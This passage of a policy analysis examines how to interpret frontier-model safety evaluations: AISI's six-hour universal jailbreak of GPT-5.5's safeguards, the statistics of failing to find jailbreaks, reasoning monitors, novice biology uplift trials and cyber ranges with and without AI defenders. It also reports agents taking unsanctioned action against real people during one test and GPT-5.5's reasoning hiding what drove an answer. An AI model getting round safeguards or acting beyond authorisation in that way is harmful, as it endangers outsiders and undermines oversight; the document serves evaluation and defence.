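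A test's token budget can also be larger than the attackers in question could afford. Success with 100 million tokens is weaker evidence about a teenager with little money than about an organised gang. That difference may not last long, since Irregular, an AI security company, found that each success on its long attack scenarios cost 2.7 times less on average with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4.

### Days of access, and what the evaluator can see

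Testers need time to adapt their tools to a new model, review what it did and try again. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, compared with the maximum of 30 days in the voluntary American framework. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during what it called "a limited window" in March 2026.

A short testing window makes a model look safer, because the testers stop before they have found the best way to use it. This matters most for slow tests. If one attempt takes three days, a team with eight days can learn from only one or two attempts, while attackers can keep working for as long as the model is available. But if the developer keeps training the model during a longer test, the testers may spend a month studying a checkpoint that nobody will release. The best remedy is to spend most of the time on an early checkpoint and save a few days for the final one.

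Evaluators also learn more if they can see a record of each step the model took, and not only its final answer, because they can then find out why an attempt failed. AISI's caution about the early failure on "Cooling Tower" depended on knowing where the model got stuck, and the newer checkpoint's three completions support that caution. A score of zero alone would have made the model look safer than AISI had reason to think. Evaluators can also use these records to identify successes that overstate a model's ability, for instance when it came across the answer and did not need the skill.

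Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI found that automated monitors that could read GPT-5.5's reasoning were substantially better at working out what the model was doing than monitors that saw only its actions. But an evaluator who reads only the reasoning can miss what influenced an answer. In one medical test, GPT-5.5 became more likely to adopt a patient's own diagnosis as its final answer, even though its written reasoning did not visibly treat the diagnosis as evidence.

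Further access, such as to the weights or the filters' rules, would let evaluators look for weaknesses directly. In a safeguard test, this access can make a product look more dangerous than it is, because the testers know things that most attackers would have to discover. I would accept that error when the test is meant to rule out a danger, because some attackers will eventually learn the same things.

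### The safeguard test of GPT-5.5

In six hours, AISI found a universal jailbreak that was directly relevant to the decision to release GPT-5.5 to everyone. The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in sessions where the model used tools over many turns.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards. The version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify the final safeguards before OpenAI released the model.

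OpenAI also had evidence from outside testers it had hired to attack the safeguards. It reported that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from their work, but it did not state that the configuration also blocked the jailbreaks AISI had found. Even a defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one, so a fresh attempt by AISI would have been better evidence than a replay of old attacks.

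Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the public was left with only OpenAI's word. He accepted that the new safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring and account bans gave further protection. Monitoring and bans matter because a jailbreak that works in a test doesn't show how long a criminal could use it before OpenAI closed the account. But a criminal group could easily spare six hours of a specialist's time, and it could open another account if it lost one.

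AISI's result is therefore strong evidence that the earlier safeguards were weak and modest evidence about the ones OpenAI shipped. The configuration problem should not have counted in the product's favour, because it left unanswered whether the shipped safeguards worked, which was the most important question about the release. AISI might have answered it with a corrected version and a few more days.

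### What "none found" is worth

Suppose AISI had received a working version, spent 40 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. To estimate how much that would prove, assume for simplicity that a team finds jailbreaks at a constant average rate and needs T hours on average to find one. The chance that it finds none in N hours is then e^(−N/T).

| Average time this team needs | Chance of finding none in 6 hours | Chance of finding none in 40 hours |
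|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 37% | 0.1% |
| 40 hours | 86% | 37% |
| 400 hours | 99% | 90% |

Forty hours of testing without a jailbreak would almost rule out safeguards as weak as the ones AISI first broke. But that result would be only about 2.5 times as likely if a jailbreak took 400 hours to find on average as if it took 40, and it would hardly distinguish 400 hours from 4,000. As a rule of thumb, to show with 95% confidence that the average exceeds some number of hours, testers must search for three times that long without finding a jailbreak.

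A 400-hour defence gives a popular model less protection because many people will attack it. If a thousand equally skilled people each spent one hour on it, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 92%, and that person could share the method with the rest. According to Anthropic's account in the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), a report by Amazon researchers of a way past Fable 5's safeguards prompted the US order against the model.

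The real search is less regular than the formula. Testers build on their earlier attempts, so the first few hours may produce nothing even against a weak defence. Their skill and inside knowledge also vary, so "40 hours" has no fixed meaning unless the testers say who did the work and what they knew. Automation makes hours an even poorer measure. In February 2026, AISI announced on its *Blog* an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

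Officials should also consider past results when a test finds no jailbreak. Since AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, "none found in 40 hours" most naturally means that this team had not found one yet. The result can still support a release if the other layers of protection can catch misuse before a jailbreak spreads.

### Access that depends on consent

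The discussion so far assumes that the evaluator gets a model to test. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had received both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Less than three months later, AISI no longer had this early access.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

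On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relayed a later Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for new models to be kept from AISI. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

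It is unclear how far the request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the cause, but Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, said that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

The White House relented about two and a half weeks after Politico's story. The Indian Express reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so the announcement doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped the conversations.

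For models on general release, AISI could presumably have signed up like any other customer, but it would have lost access to the special versions that don't refuse and the chance to report before launch. It didn't have that option for Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations could use.

AISI's dependence on consent does not necessarily bias its findings. It published the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which embarrassed a company whose cooperation it needs. On 28 September, while the White House request was still in force, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI would probably have handled both cases differently if it were softening its conclusions to protect its access, though outsiders cannot know what it chose not to publish.

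The larger effect is on which tests take place. AISI designs its own tasks and draws its own conclusions, but the developer decides which checkpoint AISI gets and when. In the GPT-5.5 safeguard test, OpenAI also supplied the malicious requests. In September a foreign government could also decide whether AISI got a model. AISI then did not test one of the most capable models in the world, for which an independent result would have been most useful. There is no sign that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because it feared the result, but a developer that did fear a result could refuse in the same way, and officials could not reliably tell the two cases apart.

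## How closely the task resembles the real danger

An evaluator with the right version of a model and plenty of time still has to decide what the model should attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks on a single attempt. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the same model found and exploited only 16.1% of the target flaws in real web applications. An official who wants to know whether GPT-5.5 can break into a company has to work out which test more closely resembles a real break-in.

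A test has internal validity if it measures what its makers say it measures, and external validity if the result also holds in the situation the decision is about. A spelling test printed too faintly to read lacks internal validity, because it partly measures eyesight. A clearly printed one measures spelling, but it is poor evidence of whether a child can write a good letter.

Refusals often damage internal validity. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of SecureBio's biology sets. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make the score depend on how often the model refuses as well as on its knowledge, but leaving them out bases the score only on the questions the model answered, which may be the easier ones.

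External validity depends largely on test realism, which has four parts:

- The task is what the model has to do. Finding a flaw that somebody has planted is different from finding out whether there is one.
- The setting is where it happens, such as a network of three computers or three hundred.
- The resources are the time, money, tools and human help available.
- The consequences are what a mistake costs. An intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access or go to prison, while a model on AISI's ranges lost nothing.

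A test can be realistic in some ways and artificial in others. Liu and colleagues, for example, used real software but stopped each attempt after two hours.

### From questions to live systems

The simplest cyber test is a list of questions, such as what kind of flaw a piece of code contains. These questions cost little to run, and anyone can reuse them on the next model. But a model may know how an attack works and be unable to carry it out. The AI Security Institute began tracking cyber abilities in 2023 by probing models in conversation, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and later simulated networks as the models improved.

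Capture-the-flag tasks require the model to act, and a computer can check the flag. Mythos Preview's average of 73% on AISI's expert tasks, over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each, is therefore good evidence of technical skill. But the format also gives the model a large hint by revealing that there is an exploitable flaw, whereas real attackers spend much of their time on systems where they find nothing.

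Nobody can calculate the success rate of a whole attack from a score like this. If every step of AISI's 32-step company network were as hard as an expert task, and the model had one independent try at each, its chance of finishing would be 0.73^32, or about one in 24,000. Mythos Preview actually finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Many of the steps must be easier than an expert task, and a model that fails at one can usually try again. An official who had only the capture-the-flag score could have guessed far too high or far too low.

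Simulated networks replace this guess with a measurement, but somebody has to build and maintain them. Six senior security experts helped build AgentCyberRange, which has two parts. In web exploitation, the model gets the address of a web application and must find and exploit its flaws. The 15 applications contain 110 flaws, including 18 that were not publicly known and 36 that the researchers planted. In post-exploitation, the model gets an entry point to a network like a company's and must take over as many machines as it can. The eight networks contain 156 internal machines, 113 of them decoys.

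GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best of the six systems tested, with 16.1% on web exploitation and 31.7% on post-exploitation. With more detailed hints, such as which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each had, it reached 33.0% and 46.3%. The web result improved mostly because the model no longer had to search. Without hints, it found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the start page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. In one network, the systems took over the company's wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the passwords that would have led them further.

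Capture-the-flag tasks hide this weakness because they give away most of what the model would otherwise have to search for. But realism explains only part of the difference between 66.7% and 16.1%. AISI's token budget was probably larger, and Liu and colleagues note that longer runs or better tools might raise their scores. The two percentages also measure different things. An attacker may need only one serious flaw in an application, and over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found at least one of the listed flaws in 12 of the 15 applications (80%). Some of those flaws would not let an intruder in, so 80% overestimates the rate of successful break-ins, but 16.1% could easily be too low.

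The automatic marking also left out some of what the models achieved. Models got credit only for exploiting a flaw on the researchers' list, at the right address. GPT-5.5 also found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, that might have let an attacker take control of the service. This flaw did not count towards the score because it was not on the list. Excluding it is reasonable for comparing models, but an official asking whether GPT-5.5 can find new flaws in real software should give it more weight than the percentage.

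Live systems are the most realistic setting. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre in June 2026, describes a month in which staff from nine public organisations used frontier models to scan the government's own public code. They reported 407 findings. One critical flaw let an outsider run commands on a government build server by posting a comment on a public page. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff salaries.

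The exercise is strong evidence that these models can help experts find serious flaws in real government software. It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because the teams were defending, they had the source code, and people checked the models' work. Some of the 407 weaknesses were already known and under control, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre gave no count of false alarms. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed, so the exercise cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

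With well-designed tools, many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well. If attackers can build similar tools, withholding the newest model hinders them less than its benchmark lead suggests, at least for code scanning.

AISI has also used its own working systems in a two-week exercise, which it reported in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Such exercises are hard to repeat because a responsible owner fixes the flaws, so the next model faces a different system. They can also harm outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test with open internet access.

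### Questions about biology and chemistry

In biology, testers use questions, written plans and laboratory work on harmless substitutes. No responsible tester will run the real task, because that would mean helping novices make a dangerous virus.

Multiple-choice tests are the cheapest to run. One public set, WMDP-Chem, has 408 questions on hazardous chemistry with four options each. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a model developer, gives scores of 58.6% to 78.2% for several models. Random guessing would score about 25%, so these scores overstate the models' knowledge. A model that could answer 45% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 59%.

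More realistic questions usually lower the scores. The biology test *LABBench2* (2026) requires written answers instead of multiple choice, and the model must find information in files or databases. Models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46% compared with an earlier version of the test. Part of that fall probably comes from the loss of lucky guesses rather than the difficulty of real research.

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. It came out in October 2026 through a partnership between the American evaluator CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Scale ran about 30 models on the questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were right about half the time, and the best model was right about 67% of the time. The models also answered most of the questions they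 had recognised as open to misuse.

Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, which helps internal validity but does little for external validity. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that her team wanted to study how much "uplift" a novice could get, meaning how much more they could do with a model than without one. Accuracy on questions doesn't measure uplift. To measure it, testers need people to attempt the same task with and without the model.

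Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, show how much a model's usefulness depends on the person using it. Leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices helped by models scored 28%. They may have had older models, but they also likely asked the wrong things or failed to recognise a good answer.

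Question sets also become less useful over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer show differences between models. Recent gains were concentrated in the hard tasks, which researchers think matter most for real risks. An average over a whole set can therefore hide an improvement that officials should worry about.

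### The laboratory trial

The best public evidence on what novices can do with a model's help is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

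Participants worked on five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. In the model group, 4 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The result surprised people in the field. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts to predict it. Hong and colleagues give the group's forecast as 27% with a model and 12% without. Both figures were too high, and the expected benefit from the models did not appear.

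Nine successes among 153 people are too few to rule out a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with success so rare, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. If an official initially thinks models are equally likely to double the odds or do nothing, learning only that the trial found no significant difference should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. This assumes a useless model would produce that result 95% of the time. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%. The model group did slightly worse, so the evidence against uplift is a little stronger than these figures suggest.

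After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues decided to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit, though they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. The model group also did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The combined analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance, but it uses much more of the evidence than the nine successes do.

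The trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects and harder in others.

| Part of realism | Easier than a real attempt | Harder than a real attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Simplified DNA assembly; no need to join the tasks into one project | A new subject for nearly everyone, with no written instructions |
| Setting | A laboratory ready for use | Irrelevant materials mixed in with the right ones |
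| Resources | Models without their safety filters; all materials supplied | Eight weeks, no study at home, no help from other people |
| Consequences | Unlimited attempts, no risk of arrest or infection | Little at stake beyond pay and a bonus |

It is hard to tell whether the trial was easier or harder than a real attack. A terrorist would have to buy equipment without attracting attention, which the trial left out, but could spend a year on the project or ask a friend with a biology degree for help.

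The age of the models is a more serious problem, because a release decision is about a new model. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see where the DNA task went wrong. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 counted as having requested the correct ones, but many had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded.

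So the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with the roughly 21% that the original count suggests. The 29 were probably more able than average, and the published comparison doesn't show that the internet group chose any better. Even so, much of the failure happened before any step that required manual skill. A language model can choose the pieces by itself, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

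Many people expect novices to be held back by their lack of "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that comes only from doing laboratory work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices with only the internet managed cell culture, which researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that watching someone work taught them things that text did not.

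AISI's own results look much more alarming. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with a model's help as with the internet alone, and that AISI tested this in a physical laboratory. This result is compatible with the trial's, because writing a workable plan is only part of recreating a virus. An official worried about trained biologists who lack a plan should give AISI's figure a lot of weight. The trial is more relevant to complete beginners, but its estimate is probably too low for the models of late 2026.

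### Whether more realism is always better

A more realistic test is not always more useful to officials, because it can take too long to inform a release decision. One of the trial's organisers writes in a post for METR (2026) that it took four people more than a year to set up and run, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The results came out six months after the last session. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 before its launch, so a trial like this could not have informed the decision to release it.

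A trial can cost less than a set of test questions. The trial cost $1.9 million, while the organiser estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an earlier set of biology questions. But testers can reuse questions on every new checkpoint at almost no cost, whereas a new trial needs new novices, because the old ones have learned from taking part. Adding another model to a trial already under way is fairly cheap.

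Realism can also make a test less informative. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that even a very useful model might have made no visible difference. The individual steps were less like a complete project but showed more about what the models contributed. A cyber range so realistic that every model fails at the first machine would not help anyone choose between them. The best test is hard enough to resemble the danger in the ways that matter, but easy enough that models of different ability get different results.

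How a test needs to resemble the real situation depends on the claim it is meant to support. Testing whether a model can take over a company requires a simulated office network, but testing whether it can find flaws in published code doesn't, and including the network would add cost and chance variation. Evaluators should therefore state which parts of the real situation they left out and whether each omission probably raised or lowered the result. Just calling a test "realistic" is nearly useless, since AgentCyberRange and the laboratory trial both fit that description and both leave out a great deal.

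The organiser of the trial proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests, which evaluators would still run on every model. If models that do better on virology questions also help novices more in the laboratory, a new model's score on those questions becomes better evidence. If the scores rise but the laboratory results don't, officials should give the questions less weight. The comparison would have to be repeated, because the relationship may change as models improve and people get better at using them.

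The proposal works only for releases that a developer can reverse or restrict. If a trial in June shows that a model released in March is more helpful than anyone thought, the developer can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. METR's post makes an exception for releases that nobody can roll back. A model with published weights would therefore need its laboratory trial before release, even if the trial takes a year.

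## Active defenders: what a test without them can show

In most published cyber tests, nobody tries to stop the model. AISI's April ranges had no security staff to notice an intruder and lock it out, which is the main reason AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Two other sets of results bear on that question. In April, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI attacker's success on the same networks with and without AI defenders. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described attacks on a much better protected network, though it also had no security team.

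### What "defended" can mean

People use "defended" for at least five different things, and a network or a test can have some of them without the others.

- Hardened configuration means that administrators have closed the easy ways in, for example by replacing default passwords, installing updates and limiting which machines can reach each other.
- Automated endpoint protection is software on each computer that blocks or reports suspicious programs.
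- Monitoring means that a person or an automated system gathers reports from the whole network and looks for signs of an attack. Large organisations often have a security operations centre for this.
- Incident response is the action that follows, such as disconnecting a machine, changing stolen passwords and removing the intruder.
- A penalty for alerts belongs to the test, not to the network. The model loses marks, or the attempt ends, when it does something that would have set off an alarm.

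An active defender monitors for attacks and responds to them. Without one, nobody reads the reports from endpoint protection software, so it helps only against what it can block by itself. The table shows what each test included.

| Test | Hardened configuration | Endpoint protection | Monitoring | Incident response | Penalty for alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | No | No | No | No | No |
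| "Cooling Tower" | Not stated | No | No | No | No |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attacker alone | Varied | On some networks | Tools on some networks, nobody watching | No | No |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with defenders | Defender could add it | On some networks | Yes, by AI | Yes, by AI | No, but the attacker could lose access |
| Zero Energy | Yes | Yes | No security team | No | None reported |

None of these tests included a human security team.

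### The April ranges

In April, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts at "The Last Ones". Across all ten, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

These scores measure how far a model got, regardless of how easily its activity could be detected. A model that guessed a password after two hundred tries would score the same as one that guessed it on the first. The difference would probably matter a great deal on a network with a security team, which could notice the repeated guesses. The ranges also had no defensive tools, although the AI Security Institute noted that real networks often have them.

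The way AISI built the ranges also helps the model. AISI says its experts arranged the flaws in each network into a chain of attack that begins once the attacker has access to the network. The model therefore doesn't have to break in, and a way through is guaranteed to exist. A real company's network may have no such chain, or may have one that nobody has found.

In April, the AI Security Institute expected that cyber ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish the range "The Last Ones", again with no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

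### What happened when researchers added AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was written mostly by researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, along with three from CYBER RANGES, which sells security exercises to governments and armed forces. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary hacking tools. It received the address of an entry point but no network map or passwords.

The researchers first ran the attacker without a defender. On MHBench, an open-source set of simulated networks, it captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) across eight networks. On two exercises from CYBER RANGES, it eventually gained control of the central systems that manage all user accounts. The researchers summarise these undefended results as success rates of 41% to 100%.

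The researchers then added defenders, which were also AI models. A defender could read logs, change firewall rules and passwords, stop programs and isolate machines. On two of the MHBench networks, the researchers compared a defender on one machine with defenders that covered every machine. Each session lasted an hour.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders covering every machine |
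|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |

A single defender made little difference on the larger network, because the attacker could use other machines with the same flaw. Full coverage stopped the attacker completely, but mostly by hardening machines rather than catching an intruder. An unopposed attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to reach its first flag, while one defender with access to all six machines on the small network secured them in about three minutes. The result might have been very different if the attacker had already been inside when the defender arrived.

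On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This would stop an intruder, but it would also stop the company from working. The score counted only captured flags, so it didn't penalise the defenders for the outage. Real security teams can't shut everything down every time they suspect an attack, so the score of zero on this network makes the defence look better than it was.

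The two CYBER RANGES exercises were larger and more realistic. One represented a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defenders had a map of the network, administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start. The researchers tried Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

| Exercise | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
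|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 11 machines lost in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines lost in 12 h 9 min | 11 machines lost in 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and agency | 16 machines lost over about 48 h | None lost in 6 h 53 min | None lost in 4 h 39 min |

At the technology company, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, and Opus 4.6 after about two hours. But alias2-mini changed none of the passwords that mattered and locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour, so its early detection achieved nothing. Opus 4.6 changed the passwords but left the monitoring system on its factory settings, and the attacker found the new passwords recorded there. Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed but still lost.

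Neither Opus 4.6 nor alias2-mini lost any machines in the healthcare exercise. Opus 4.6 detected the attack within 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, while alias2-mini concentrated on the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute alias2-mini's result mainly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were in place before the exercise began. These protections may also explain much of Opus 4.6's result.

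The attacker also had less time when it faced defenders. It completely took over the healthcare exercise only after several sessions totalling about 48 hours, while the defended sessions lasted less than seven hours. The researchers ended the defended sessions because the attacker had stopped making progress. In an undefended session of 4 hours 10 minutes, the attacker had taken over three machines, so a fair comparison for sessions of that length would be three machines against none, rather than sixteen against none.

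The paper's main finding is that AI defenders cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% appears to be the 6 machines lost at the technology company divided by the 11 lost without a defender. It isn't the probability that an attack is stopped or succeeds, because the attacker took control of the company's accounts in that session. The range also leaves out the tests with single-machine defenders, where the attacker still took 60% to 70% of the flags, and the session in which alias2-mini made no difference.

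An official can conclude from this that the quality of the defence matters more than whether a defender is present. The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers ran only one session for each combination of commercial exercise and defender, and both companies have a commercial interest in exercises or defensive models that work. Later models have also overtaken the attacker that the researchers tested.

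Another advantage of AI defenders, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, is that they will improve along with the attackers, so the test will stay difficult. That is useful for ranking models, but it can mislead an official deciding on a release. If the attacker wins half the time both this year and next, the score will be the same, even though next year's attacker is far more dangerous to a firm that hasn't improved its security. Testers who use AI defenders should keep at least one unchanged from year to year.

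### Zero Energy

Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), presents it as a test of whether models can find their own way through a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review Zero Energy's security design.

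The fullest press account, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separately managed groups of accounts and computers, one for the company's general business, one for its administrators and one for its researchers. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and the computers ran endpoint protection.

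Each model began on a computer connected to the network, without a login for any of the company's accounts. It had to obtain the scrambled password of the research group's main administrator, which would give it control of that group's Windows computers. AISI gave the models only this objective.

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
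| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved it | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". AISI misjudged how well its own range would resist these models, which is a reason for caution about any guess, including its own, at how much a security team would have helped.

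The models also formed theories about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way on its earlier ranges. It had not planted a solution for them to find, and their way of working makes the result harder to dismiss as solving a puzzle.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence about other hardened networks, because every run used Zero Energy. If the network's designers had overlooked one serious weakness, the model could have found it in all twelve runs. Officials would have learned more from runs on twelve different networks, though these would have cost far more to build.

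### Which way each departure biases the result

Zero Energy differed from a well-run company in several ways. The table shows whether each difference probably made the test overestimate or underestimate a real attacker's chance of success.

| Departure | Likely bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No security team, no human or AI response | Too high | Nobody could remove the model after an alert |
| Credential Guard off | Too high | A Windows feature that protects login secrets was missing |
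| Updates from before September 2026 | Too high for a firm that updates quickly | Later fixes were missing |
| Router error | Too high for an attack from outside | The models could skip the outer machines |
| Safeguards disabled | Too high for ordinary users of the public models | The released models refuse or block some requests |
| Internet off | Too low | The models could not look anything up or fetch tools |
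| No human help; limited budget and tools | Too low | An expert could redirect a model that gets stuck |
| Small network without cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear | The model has less to search, but also fewer forgotten weaknesses to find |

AISI turned off Credential Guard because it worked poorly on the range, where virtual machines ran inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard isolates login secrets from the rest of a computer, so turning it off helped the models only if their attacks relied on secrets it protects. Rerunning the successful attacks on physical machines with Credential Guard on would show whether its absence helped those attacks.

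The router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. AISI, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, called this a position of "assumed compromise". The error does little to weaken claims about what a model can do once an intruder is inside. But an attacker who starts outside would have to complete a whole stage that the models skipped. They might have managed it, but the test provides no evidence that they could. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test both starting positions in the next version.

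The test's narrow goal also makes the result look more alarming than it should. To succeed, the models had to recover one administrator's password in scrambled form, but they didn't have to steal research, damage anything or keep their access for a month. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports AISI's view that the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network.

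According to KBY Technologies, AISI also called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for what the models can do under the test's conditions, but a security team could push real attackers' success rate below the rate on Zero Energy.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though it didn't face a security team either. This is fairly good evidence that it couldn't have beaten the same network with a security team, at least with similar tools and a similar budget. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is therefore strong evidence of a real improvement, even if an official doubts that either Astra model could get past a good team.

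How much disabling safeguards biases the result depends on the release decision. The result overstates what someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account could do, but is much closer to what a thief who stole the model's weights could do. It is also relevant to models with published weights, because users can remove their safeguards. In a post quoted by Help Net Security, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that open models trail the frontier by four to six months, and that models with abilities like Astra's will probably be openly available during 2027. If he is right, companies have only a few months to prepare, whatever OpenAI does with its safeguards.

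### Which defender is the right comparison

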